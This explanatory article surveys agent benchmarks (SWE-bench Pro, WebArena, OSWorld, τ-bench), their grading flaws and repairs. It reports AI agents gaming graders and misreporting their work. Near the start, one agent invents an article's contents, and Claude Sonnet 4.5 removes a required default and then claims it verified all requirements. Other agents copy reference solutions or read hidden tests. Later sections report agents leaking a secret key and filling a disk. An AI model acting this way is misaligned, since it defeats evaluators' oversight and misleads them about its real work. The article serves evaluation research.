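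One agent passed a task without solving it. It fetched a web page that returned only the opening words of an article, then claimed that the article listed a certain artwork as number 17, and the grader accepted the answer. The agent had probably made this up, but there was no evidence that it was deliberately exploiting a weakness in the grader. There was evidence of intent in an attempt at a task from the software project Flipt. The instructions said that a version setting should default to "1.0". Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the default, saw existing tests fail, removed it again, and reported that it had verified all requirements. The attempt passed because the tests never checked the default.

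### A rise and a sudden fall

To compare models, Luo and colleagues used tasks that the models from one developer had all passed. The newest model from each developer passed fewer of these tasks, so its rate covers a smaller set. The results for the original version of SWE-bench Pro were:

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed violation | 95% interval | Tasks with any unearned pass |
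|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) | 15–38% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) | 60–84% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) | 4–25% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 (2%) | 1–7% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) | 59–76% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 (0%) | 0–4% | 4% |

The last column matters most for GPT-5.1 Codex, which had almost no confirmed violations even though the judges rejected 30% of its passes, mostly without finding evidence of exploitation. An evaluator who counted only deliberate exploitation would have trusted its score too much.

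The rise between generations came almost entirely from tasks that the older model had passed without a violation. Fable 5 had violations on 25 tasks where Opus 4.7 had none, and the reverse happened on one task. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.1 Codex, the counts were 70 and 1.

Luo and colleagues call the comparisons descriptive and do not conclude from the fall in violations that the newest models behave better. They used records of earlier runs, which differed in whether the agent could reach the network or the reference solution. Most of the fall was in violations that used reference solutions or other hidden answers. Across all five benchmarks, these went from 33 for Fable 5 to 7 for Fable 5.1, and from 84 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 for GPT-6 Astra. Differences in access may therefore explain some of the fall. The number of attempts differed too. Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and Fable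 5 had one, and a single bad pass was enough to count a task as a violation, so the rise from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 may be larger than the table shows.

Another difficulty is that a model that stops exploiting a task may fail it, and the task then drops out of the comparison instead of counting as a legitimate pass. To check how much this mattered, Luo and colleagues looked at Fable 5 on only the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. Fable 5 had violations on 24 of them, or 67%, so the difference in which tasks the models passed explains about 7 points of the 62-point fall.

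The same effect can make a better model look worse on a leaderboard. Out of 70 tasks, Fable 5 passed 52 and Fable 5.1 passed 36, so the usual score fell from 74% to 51%. Excluding tasks with a violation leaves Fable 5 with 13 passes and Fable 5.1 with 32. This count is too harsh on Fable 5, which could probably have solved some of the excluded tasks honestly. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a frontier model copied the reference solution on 351 tasks that it passed. The model still passed 237 of them after Scale AI closed off access.

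The other four benchmarks had far fewer violations, with SWE-bench Pro accounting for 138 of the 196 model-and-task combinations with a violation. The highest violation rate for any model was 3.8% on MCP Atlas, which tests the use of online tools, 10% on the test-writing part of SWE Atlas, and 12.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional computer tasks, it was 12.5%, but Fable 5 also had many unearned passes without a confirmed violation, which brought its total to 10 of 21 tasks. That figure is very uncertain because there were so few tasks.

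### How far to trust the judges

Two of the audit's authors independently labeled 39 trajectories. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate or unearned in 34 cases (87%), which sounds good, but people can agree often by chance if nearly all cases get the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

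Here κ was only 0.25, which implies that chance would have produced about 83% agreement. With all three labels, the authors agreed on 31 cases and κ was 0.54. The automated judges matched the authors on all 31.

Those 31 were the clear cases, however, and even a perfect result on 31 cases is compatible with an error rate of almost 10%. In every disagreement, the same person was stricter, so the measured rate depends partly on how strict the reader is. Differences in strictness could hardly explain a rise from 24% to 73%, but they could easily explain the gap on Terminal-Bench between Claude Opus 4.8, which had violations on one of 67 tasks, and Opus 5, which had them on three.

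### Repairing a task

After confirming a violation, Scale AI looks for how the agent reached the protected information and makes the smallest change that blocks that route. It rebuilds the task, replays the recorded attempt, which should now fail, and checks that the reference solution still passes. Then it runs new attempts and sends any that pass to the same judges. If no agent can pass honestly after the repair, Scale AI doesn't yet approve the task for reuse.

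Luo and colleagues followed three tasks through this process. In one, a settings file pointed to the reference solution, but the harness never used that setting, so the repair had to change the environment in which the agent worked. In another, about reconstructing a robot's design, three models had found the answer in different places, so blocking one place would not have helped. After Scale AI blocked all of those places, each model had three new attempts, and the only pass was a single one by Fable 5. The task was still solvable, but much harder than the earlier passes had suggested.

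In the remaining case, a replay was not enough to test the repair. The first repair closed the path that the agent had used, and the replay failed as intended. But a copy of the hidden test was still readable elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts found it. The replay couldn't reveal this copy because it only repeated the earlier agent's actions. After Scale AI removed the copy, no further attempt reached the hidden test, and one passed by solving the task. Luo and colleagues treat repair as continuing maintenance because a few clean attempts can't prove that no other path exists, and a stronger model may find one later.

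### Wrong grades and version 2

The grader also made mistakes. In May 2026, the start-up Datacurve reviewed a set of SWE-bench Pro trials and reported that the benchmark had given the wrong verdict in about a third of them, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve had an interest in the result because it was launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, but other audits also found serious problems.

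In July, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. The engineers judged 249 to be broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. OpenAI's estimate doesn't directly confirm Datacurve's figure, because OpenAI counted tasks and Datacurve counted attempts. An overly strict test still grades many attempts correctly.

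The audits disagree about which fault is most common. The LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* examined 100 random tasks and mostly found tests that were too lenient. One task asks for a way to register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. OpenAI's engineers judged lenient tests to be the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are more likely to reveal a strict test than a lenient one.

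Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro in October 2026. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing tasks that automated audits had flagged. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. For 141 of the 480 affected tasks, the main fault was a test that required something the instructions didn't mention.

One task, from the security scanner Vuls, is to list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, agents used the folder name "Sample.app", as the instructions seemed to require, but the test expected "Sample". No agent solved the task until the engineers clarified the instructions, after which all five systems in the comparison did. The engineers corrected instructions and left the tests almost entirely alone, because loosening a test would change what the benchmark measures. Each time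 they corrected a flagged task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the fix wrote a solution from the new instructions. Scale AI kept the correction only if that solution passed.

In the new version, agents have no access to the web, and the grader applies their patch to a clean copy of the project. These measures stop an agent from looking up a fix, but it could still reproduce one from its training data, since all the fixes are older than the models. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks and the weakest of the eleven systems solved 87.2%, so the benchmark is close to saturation. Dan and colleagues also selected 51 hard tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

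Agents can still pass some tasks without solving them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) searched for false solutions to 100 tasks from version 2 and found at least one that passed for 23 of them. Some of these solutions handled only the inputs that appeared in the tests. The 23% is not an estimate of how many real passes are unearned, because the search looked for solutions the graders would accept and did not examine what agents actually did, as the audit by Luo and colleagues did. For each of the 23 tasks, the search also produced a repair that rejects the false solution.

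Dan and colleagues describe SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a repair separate from Scale AI's. Closing off access to solutions in that project turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 failures into passes. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, any hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner set of tasks that exists.

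## WebArena, OSWorld and checks of the final state

A coding benchmark can run tests on the program an agent writes. Publishing a forum post or clearing a browser's cookies leaves no program to test, so the grader has to inspect the website or computer afterwards, as in the flight-booking example. WebArena used this method for websites and OSWorld used it for whole desktop computers. Both marked some failed attempts as successful and some successful ones as failed, and both now have corrected versions.

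### WebArena's copies of working websites

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on websites that evaluators host on their own machines. The researchers sorted about 200 examples from their own browser histories and chose the four most prominent types of site: an online shop, a discussion forum like Reddit, the code-hosting platform GitLab, and the management pages behind an online shop. Each site runs open-source software with data sampled from its public counterpart. The agent can also use a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of English Wikipedia. A script returns everything to the same starting state.

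WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates with replaceable parts. Depending on the task, the agent must answer a question, find a page or change something on a site. To grade an answer, the grader checks that it is identical to a reference answer, checks that it contains certain words, or has GPT-4 judge whether it means the same as the reference. To grade a change, a short program finds the relevant content on the site and looks for keywords in it.

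One task is to post a question on the forum asking whether the user needs a car in New York. Its checker has four lines:

1. Find the web address of the latest post.
2. Open that page and copy the text of the post.
3. Check that the address contains "/f/nyc", which marks the New York section of the forum.
4. Check that the text contains "a car in NYC".

The attempt passes if both checks succeed. The agent can reach the forum by any route and word most of the post as it likes. But a post reading "Do I need a car in New York City?" would fail because it lacks the exact phrase, while "I just sold a car in NYC" would pass. An agent that also deleted the user's older posts would still pass, because the checker doesn't cover them.

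WebArena also includes impossible tasks, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't list, and the agent should answer that these can't be done. When the instructions told GPT-4 to stop at impossible tasks, it also gave up on 54.9% of the possible ones, and its overall score was 11.70%. Without that instruction it scored 14.41%, the best result at launch. Five graduate students in computer science completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks, taking 110 seconds on average. Half of their failures came from misreading the request or leaving it unfinished, for example by giving a distance when the task asked for a travel time.

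### Errors in both directions

Zhu and colleagues audited ten benchmarks and estimated that WebArena overstated agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. Part of the problem was the check for certain words, which ignores the rest of the answer. An agent could pass by copying out a whole page, as long as the right name was somewhere in it.

The model judge also made mistakes, although Zhou and colleagues had tested it before release and found it almost perfect. One question is about the time needed to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, and the reference answer is 63 minutes. The judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which makes 53. It also accepted empty replies to impossible tasks, so an agent that did nothing could pass them.

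*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) found many cases of the opposite error, in which a successful attempt was marked as a failure. The study ran GPT-5.5 in four configurations on WebArena-Lite, a 165-task subset, and had people review every failed attempt against the state of the site, the screenshots and the final answer. They found 9 to 14 wrongly failed attempts per configuration, and correcting these raised the scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. The best configuration went from 51 successes to 63. In some cases the answer was right but in the wrong format, and in others the agent had made the requested change but the checker did not detect it.

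These errors could also have led to a false conclusion about the effect of the action limit. In one configuration, raising the limit from 15 actions to 25 appeared to reduce the agent's successes from 49 to 43. After the human review, the counts were 58 and 57, so the longer limit had made almost no difference.

The reviewers looked only at failed attempts, so their corrections could only raise scores. The two audits are therefore compatible, and neither measures WebArena's net error for a current model.

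WebArena Verified, a corrected version from 2025, has revised instructions and reference answers. Its grader follows fixed rules and inspects a recording of the browser's network traffic as well as the agent's reply. *Environment Maps* (2026) compared this grader with custom checkers in the style of the original and found that the custom checkers had passed some attempts with badly formatted or invented answers.

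However, inspecting the traffic can fail an agent that completes a task in a different way, because some tasks pass only if the browser sent one particular request. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tested an agent that can use a site's programming interface instead of its pages, and so may never send that request. To grade it fairly, the researchers kept the revised instructions but restored WebArena's original checks of the answer or the site for the tasks that had used them.

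### A whole computer in OSWorld

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to tasks on a desktop computer. It has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a Linux operating system, with real programs such as the Chrome browser, LibreOffice suite, Thunderbird email program and GIMP image editor. The tasks run in a *virtual machine*, a computer simulated in software, so the agent can't damage the real computer and the evaluator can reset the virtual machine after each attempt. The agent sees screenshots, a text description of the items on the screen, or both, and controls the mouse and keyboard.

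A configuration file controls each attempt. A set-up script starts the machine from a saved image, downloads the task's files, opens programs and arranges the windows. Many tasks start partway through a piece of work, because that is when people usually want help. The agent then acts until it declares the task done, declares it impossible (the right answer for 30 tasks), or runs out of steps. Afterwards, the harness may save an open document or bring a window to the front. A function called a *getter* then collects the evidence, such as a spreadsheet or a settings file, and an evaluator function checks whether it meets the task's condition for success. For a task about deleting Amazon's cookies, the getter copies the browser's cookie data and the evaluator checks whether any Amazon cookies remain.

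OSWorld needed 134 different evaluator functions. Some were laborious to write because the programs were not built to be inspected from outside. To read account details from Thunderbird, for example, the researchers had to work out how to decrypt them. On average, they spent about one hour setting up each task and two hours writing and examining its grader. The whole benchmark took nine students about 1,800 hours over three months.

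When OSWorld launched, the best agent, GPT-4 working from a text description of the screen, completed 12.24% of the tasks, and no model got above 5.8% from screenshots alone. Computer science students who had not used the programs before completed 72.36%, with a median time of just under two minutes. The researchers also gave people 100 WebArena tasks and measured 88% accuracy, about ten points above the human baseline in the WebArena paper. Human baselines evidently depend a good deal on who is tested and which tasks are used.

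By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version. That is higher than the students' score, but the students worked on the uncorrected tasks and in unfamiliar programs. The leading agents are also hard to tell apart. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) could separate the top ten into only two groups, a leading pair and a larger group that was statistically tied. Only seven of the ten had published the task-by-task results needed for the comparison.

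### Broken pages and wrongly failed runs

OSWorld's virtual machine starts from the same image every time, but some of its browser tasks use live websites. Many of these tasks' graders find an item on a page by its class name or its position in the page's code, and both can change when the owner redesigns the site. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. They estimated that this lowered the Chrome score of UI-TARS, the best open-source agent on OSWorld at the time, by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, this is the largest error possible, and it is correct only if the agent would otherwise have passed all 13 broken tasks. Over all 369 tasks, the same 13 could shift a score by at most 3.5 points.

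OSWorld-Verified still wrongly scored some runs as failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 57 failed runs by three agents and found that ten (17.5%) should not have counted as failures. In eight of them, the checker rejected a valid solution. In the other two, the task was broken. One task asked the agent to display the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery. Two language models labeled each run, and people reviewed every disagreement and a sample of the cases where the models agreed. With only 57 runs, the true rate of wrongly scored failures could plausibly be from about 10% to 29%.

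An agent that scores 83.5% fails 16.5% of the tasks. If one in six of those failures were actually correct work, its real score would be about three points higher. The share of failures that are marked wrongly is probably larger for a stronger agent, because it solves most of the sound tasks but still can't pass the broken ones. But Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so they did not measure how often OSWorld's checkers pass incorrect work.

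### What a state checker has to accept and reject

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a two-part state check. *Obligations* are changes the agent must make, and *invariants* are things it must leave alone. In one task, the agent must mark all five unread invoice emails as read in a copy of Gmail. It fails if it marks only four, which misses an obligation, or if it marks all five and one unrelated message, which breaks an invariant.

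In symbols, let D be the set of changes the agent made, O the required changes and F the forbidden ones. The attempt passes if

O ⊆ D and D ∩ F = ∅,

which means that D contains everything in O and nothing in F. Changes in neither set are harmless, and the grader ignores them.

The grader in this design reads the data on the server instead of the page. Some versions of the tasks deliberately interfere with the agent. For instance, the page shows a false "Saved" message for a change that never reached the server, and the agent fails the task if it relies on that message.

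Writing down O is difficult when a task has many good solutions. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the grader's reference include every state that a successful agent could reach. OSWorld's reference left out the eight solutions that were wrongly rejected. Zhu and colleagues also recommend requiring a change complex enough that an agent is unlikely to make it by accident.

Checking that an agent did no damage is harder still, because there is no limit to the ways it could do some. With a small database, such as the one behind τ-bench's customer-service tasks, a grader can compare all the contents with the expected result. A working desktop also writes logs, temporary files and lists of recent documents, so a grader that forbade every unexpected change would fail nearly every agent. OSWorld checks only the parts of the computer that matter to the task, so an agent could fill in the right spreadsheet,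 delete an unrelated folder and still pass.

### OSWorld 2.0 and partial credit

As scores on the original tasks approached saturation, the OSWorld group built a harder benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). It has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the company's instructions, find the receipts in an email account and the charges in a bank account, and look up the employee's details in an old report. A new email that changes the claim can arrive while the agent works. If the records conflict, the agent should ask the user, who is played by another language model.

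A single pass or fail mark on a task this long would give the same zero to an agent that did nothing and to one that forgot a last attachment. OSWorld 2.0 therefore divides each task into checkpoints, 27 on average, and checks all of them in the final state, so the agent can work in any order. If c_j is 1 when checkpoint j is met and 0 otherwise, and w_j is its weight, the score for task i is

s_i = w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + … + w_mc_m,

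with weights that add up to 1. The *partial score* is the average of s_i over all tasks. *Binary completion*, the main measure, is the share of tasks with s_i = 1, which means that the agent missed nothing. Programs check most of the points. A language model handles questions such as whether an email suits its context, which account for 11.53% of the total score and never more than half of a single task.

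| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 |

Models can rank differently on partial score and binary completion. GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 but finishes clearly fewer tasks. The partial score is mainly useful for showing progress on tasks that no agent finishes. In a comparison by task length, binary completion fell to zero on tasks that take a person more than 163 minutes.

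In August 2026, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported 21.2% binary completion and a 53.3% partial score for Qwen-CUA-Max, a model with more than a trillion parameters. The model led Claude Opus 4.8 in binary completion by less than one task out of 108. Scores published as "OSWorld 2.0" may cover different tasks. *RSIAgent* (2026), for example, used an August release and only the 82 tasks that run offline. It gave a zero to one task whose set-up had failed.

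Before release, two people completed each task and several strong agents attempted it. Reviewers then looked for valid solutions that the checker had rejected and bad ones that it had accepted. One risk was that, when a task asked for the shortest walking route, a checker that looked only at the stops along the way could accept a driving route.

For some tasks, OSWorld 2.0 also checks for side effects and reports these safety results separately. In one case, an agent uploaded a project to GitLab as asked but published a secret access key along with it. Another agent saw that the disk had about 398 megabytes left, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, and filled the disk.

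A check of the final state also shows little about how the agent reached it. In about a third of 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed the visible interface, for example by reading an application's internal data through the browser. OSWorld 2.0 is meant to test whether agents can operate graphical programs, and such attempts are weak evidence of that ability, though a user who only wants the result may not mind.

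### Frozen copies and live sites

WebArena and OSWorld 2.0 both host their own websites, and OSWorld 2.0 has 31 of them. Live sites change over time, block automated visitors and keep a history that nobody can reset. On a hosted copy, the agent can also buy, post and delete without affecting anyone.

Dong and colleagues found evidence for this advantage in two other benchmarks. AssistantBench asks questions about the open web, and 5 of its 23 audited failures were due to broken tasks. In one, an agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another. In WorkArena, agents do office work in the business software ServiceNow, and the grader checks the resulting records. None of its 24 audited failures was confirmed to be wrong.

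For questions whose answers change, such as a researcher's citation count, OSWorld's getter looks up the current value on the live web during grading. This keeps the answer key up to date, but the look-up can break when the site changes. Benchmarks may also have to drop tasks when websites change. *Web$hell* (2026) used WebWalkerQA, a set of questions about live websites, and excluded every question whose source page had disappeared or no longer contained the answer.

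Frozen copies of websites can become unavailable too. *Web$hell* could run only 789 of WebArena Verified's 812 tasks, because the copy of Wikipedia needed for the other 23 could no longer be downloaded. A copy can also retain restrictions from the original software that get in an agent's way. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a limit on how often users could act on WebArena's sites stopped agents from completing tasks.

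The main drawback of freezing a site is that the test becomes less realistic, because the agent never has to cope with change. *SKILL.nb* (2026) shows that GitLab's button for viewing a project's history moved between versions 16.11 and 18.9, and that the code behind the page changed with it. An agent that has learned the layout of one version could do well on a frozen copy but struggle on the current site.

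OSWorld 2.0 reintroduces some controlled changes while the agent works. New messages arrive during some tasks, and a pop-up on a travel site keeps moving, so its close button is no longer where the screenshot showed it when the agent clicks. Scores stay comparable because every agent faces the same kinds of disruption, but the benchmark includes only the kinds its designers thought of. The team also warns that agents may learn to exploit quirks of the hosted sites over time.

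## τ-bench and repeated trials with a simulated customer

In WebArena and OSWorld, the agent usually gets the whole request at the start, but a customer-service agent has to find out what the customer wants through conversation, and sometimes it has to refuse. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench* to test this work at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a written company policy while it changes a shop's or an airline's database.

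The retail part has 115 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The airline part has 50 tasks, with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent reads and changes the records through tools, such as one that cancels a reservation. The software enforces some of the policy, for example by returning an error if the agent enters a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply other rules itself, such as how many free bags each type of customer may check.

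### A flight from New York to Seattle

In one airline task, the customer is Mia Li, who wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on May 20. Her instructions, which the agent never sees, add several conditions. She wants the cheapest economy seat, no departure before 11 a.m., three bags and no insurance. She prefers a direct flight but accepts one stop. She hopes to pay with two travel certificates, or with the larger one and a credit card if the airline accepts only one certificate. She gives information only when the agent asks for it.

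An agent running on GPT-4o completed the task in these steps:

1. It asked for her user ID and trip details and looked up her profile, which showed a gold membership and certificates for $100 and $250.
2. It searched for direct flights and found two, at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m. She rejected both as too early.
3. It searched for flights with one stop and offered two evening departures, for $255 and $261. She chose the cheaper one.
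4. It summarized the booking, including three free checked bags, and asked how she wanted to pay.
5. She asked to use both certificates. The policy allows only one per reservation, so the agent proposed the $250 certificate plus $5 on her card, and booked the flight when she agreed.

The grader compares the whole final database with the one the reference booking produces, so an agent that recorded no bags would have failed. GPT-4o never asked Mia how many bags she had. It listed the three that gold members can check for free, and she confirmed them.

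Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer certain facts. One retail customer wants to know how much she would save by returning a water bottle and how much by exchanging two other items, so the agent's messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64". The full rule is

reward = (1 if the database matches, otherwise 0) × (1 if the agent gave all required facts, otherwise 0).

OSWorld's graders are designed to accept every good end state, but Yao and colleagues narrowed each request until only one end state was right. They drafted the customer's instructions, ran an agent, and reworded anything that could lead to a different result. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked the ones that agents rarely passed for mistakes. A matching database doesn't prove that the agent followed the policy, since an agent can pass after making the right change without first asking the customer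 to confirm it, as the rules require.

### pass^k

The customer model words its messages differently each time, so evaluators can run one task repeatedly and get a different conversation with the same correct result. Yao and colleagues used this to measure reliability with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If an agent makes n attempts at each task and c of them succeed, the estimate is

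pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k).

C(c, k) counts the groups of k attempts that contain only successes. Suppose 8 of 10 attempts at a task succeed. Of the 252 possible groups of five, 56 contain only successes, so pass^5 is about 22%. Pass@5, which needs only one success, is 100%, because only two attempts failed and any group of five must include a success. For k = 1, both measures equal the plain success rate.

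Two agents with the same average score can differ a lot on pass^k. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, its pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed, is 0.9⁸ = 43%. Another agent might always succeed on half the tasks and succeed 80% of the time on the rest. Its average is also 90%, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸)/2 = 58%.

Both agents fail one request in ten, but their pass^8 scores differ because their failures are spread differently over the tasks. Pass^8 therefore doesn't measure how many customers get bad service. With the 58% agent, an airline could find out which kinds of request sometimes go wrong and give those to its staff. With the 43% agent, every kind of request carries the same risk, so the airline couldn't pick out a safer group to leave to the agent. Sorting the requests takes many attempts, though, because a task with an 80% success rate still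 passes eight times in a row 17% of the time.

Some newer tests require longer runs of success. ThinkingBox, a Microsoft benchmark that Kundu (2026) describes in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, also grades the records an agent leaves behind and checks whether the agent can succeed twenty times in a row. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts would do this only 12% of the time.

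### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The best model in 2024 was GPT-4o, which completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks, for an average of 48.2%. Its pass^8 in retail was just under 25%. If every retail task had had the same 61.2% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

Yao and colleagues also ran GPT-4o without the policy document. Its airline score fell by 22.4 percentage points and its retail score by only 4.4, so common sense was enough for most of the retail tasks it could solve.

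*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telecom tasks in which the agent has to talk the customer through steps on a simulated phone, such as turning off airplane mode. GPT-4.1 completed 34% of these tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. When the agent could operate the phone itself, GPT-4.1 scored 18 percentage points higher and o4-mini 25 points higher, so guiding the customer accounted for much of the difficulty. Newer models complete nearly all of the telecom tasks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a page that collects scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%.

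In March 2026, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* added banking tasks in which the agent has to search 698 documents for the bank's rules. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of these tasks, and the score reached only 40% when the agent was given exactly the right documents. Jain and Sandhu (2026) later measured 41–46% for GPT-5.5 in *UserProxyBench*. Sierra also added spoken conversations, in which voice agents completed 31–51% of tasks with clean audio and 26–38% with background noise, interruptions and poor connections. Text agents that reason before answering completed about 85%.

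Published results for Kolibri-1, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, cover all four text domains. In October 2026, LLM Reference's *tau-bench* listed the model at 94.7% in telecom, 76.7% in airline, 69.9% in retail and 38.1% in banking.

Very high scores on the original airline tasks would be suspicious, because the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* counts 24 of the 50 as faulty. Some of the answer keys contradict the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight that the policy says it can't cancel. The leaderboard now uses the other 26 tasks for its main results, and the top accuracy in *τ-bench (airline, clean)* is 83.1%. That agent's outcome consistency over repeated runs is 0.77 out of 1, while an agent with 78.5% accuracy gets only 0.50. Consistency alone doesn't make an agent good. An agent with 32.1% accuracy gets 0.69, presumably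 because it keeps failing the same tasks.

### The agent that does nothing

An airline agent should sometimes refuse a customer's request, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. In 38% of the original airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, the correct final database is the unchanged one, so an agent that sends only empty replies passes all of those tasks. In their audit, Zhu and colleagues pointed out that this agent's airline score of 38% is higher than GPT-4o's 35.2%. GPT-4o must have failed some of the tasks that call for no change, most likely by making changes that the policy forbids.

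The idle agent does even better on pass^k, because it never varies and so scores 38% for every k. In a table from the *τ-bench* code repository, a GPT-4o agent completes 42% of the airline tasks on a single attempt, but only 20% four times in a row.

The grader only searches the agent's messages for the required text, so an agent could also pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks by sending the customer the entire database.

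Zhu and colleagues describe the idle agent's success as a failure of task validity, because the agent can pass without knowing any ticket rules, but their score sheet lists the faulty checks under outcome validity. The right label depends on what the task is. If the agent only has to leave the booking alone, the grader is correct to pass it, and the fault is that the task doesn't test knowledge of the rules. For a test of customer service, a failure of outcome validity is the better diagnosis, because the customer needs to hear that the ticket can't be changed and the grader wrongly passes an agent that never says so.

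Barres and colleagues designed the telecom tasks so that an agent can't pass by doing nothing. A program assembles each task from small problems, such as a phone stuck in airplane mode. Each problem comes with the steps that solve it and a test of whether they worked. Before accepting a task, the program checks that it stays unsolved until every step is complete.

But they kept the old grading for airline and retail. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) still describes it as a check of the database and of the information the agent gave. τ³-Bench came with more than 75 task fixes, which *tau2 bench*, the documentation of its code, describes as corrected answers, clearer instructions and similar repairs. None of these fixes is aimed at the idle agent, so an unchanged database may still be enough to pass a refusal task. Requiring the agent to explain the refusal to the customer would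 address this directly. Evaluators could also publish the idle agent's score next to the others, so that readers can compare a score of 38% with it.

### Errors by the simulated customer

An attempt can also fail because of the customer. Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. They counted a customer's error as critical if it made the task impossible, such as a request that contradicted the customer's goal. Jain and Sandhu instead kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models play the customer.

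| Domain | Conversations with any customer error (Barres and colleagues) | Conversations with a critical error | GPT-5.5's score with seven different customers (Jain and Sandhu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% | 64–92% |
| Retail | 40% | 12% | 59–89% |
| Telecom | 16% | 6% | 83–97% |
| Banking | – | – | 41–46% |

Even a perfect agent would fail about 13% of its airline conversations with a customer like the one GPT-4.1 simulates. If these errors came at random, the agent's pass^8 would be 0.87⁸, or 33%. A low pass^k can therefore come from an unreliable customer as well as an unreliable agent. Barres and colleagues attribute the customer's lower error rate in telecom to the simulated phone, which limits what the customer can do and see.

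Most of the wide range in airline scores in the last column is due to GPT-5.4-mini. With the other customer models, GPT-5.5 scores between 80% and 92%. GPT-5.5 also attempted each task only once with each customer model, so some of the remaining difference is chance.

Jain and Sandhu then had Claude Opus 4.8 check whether the customers had followed their instructions. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the customer had broken at least one. The most common fault, with 480 cases, was giving information before the agent asked for it. One telecom customer opened the conversation with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to request. Leaks like this changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call for the same credit.

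Customers strayed from their goals less often, in 134 cases. They ended the conversation too early or accepted a result they should have refused, and these errors lowered the agent's success rate by about 52 points. A few customers also reported things that hadn't happened. For example, one said it was turning off airplane mode but never did.

Claude Opus 4.8 also wrote the criteria it applied, and it missed some errors. A separate mechanical check found 54 telecom conversations in which the customer had skipped a required action, and 23 of them had met all of Claude's criteria. The study found that customers broke their instructions most often in telecom, where Barres and colleagues had found the fewest errors. The two studies used different customer models and different standards, so their error rates aren't directly comparable.

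Yao and colleagues argued that real customers make mistakes too, and that agents should be able to handle them. This defense holds only if simulated customers behave like real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the people, gave more information at the start, and objected less when something went wrong.

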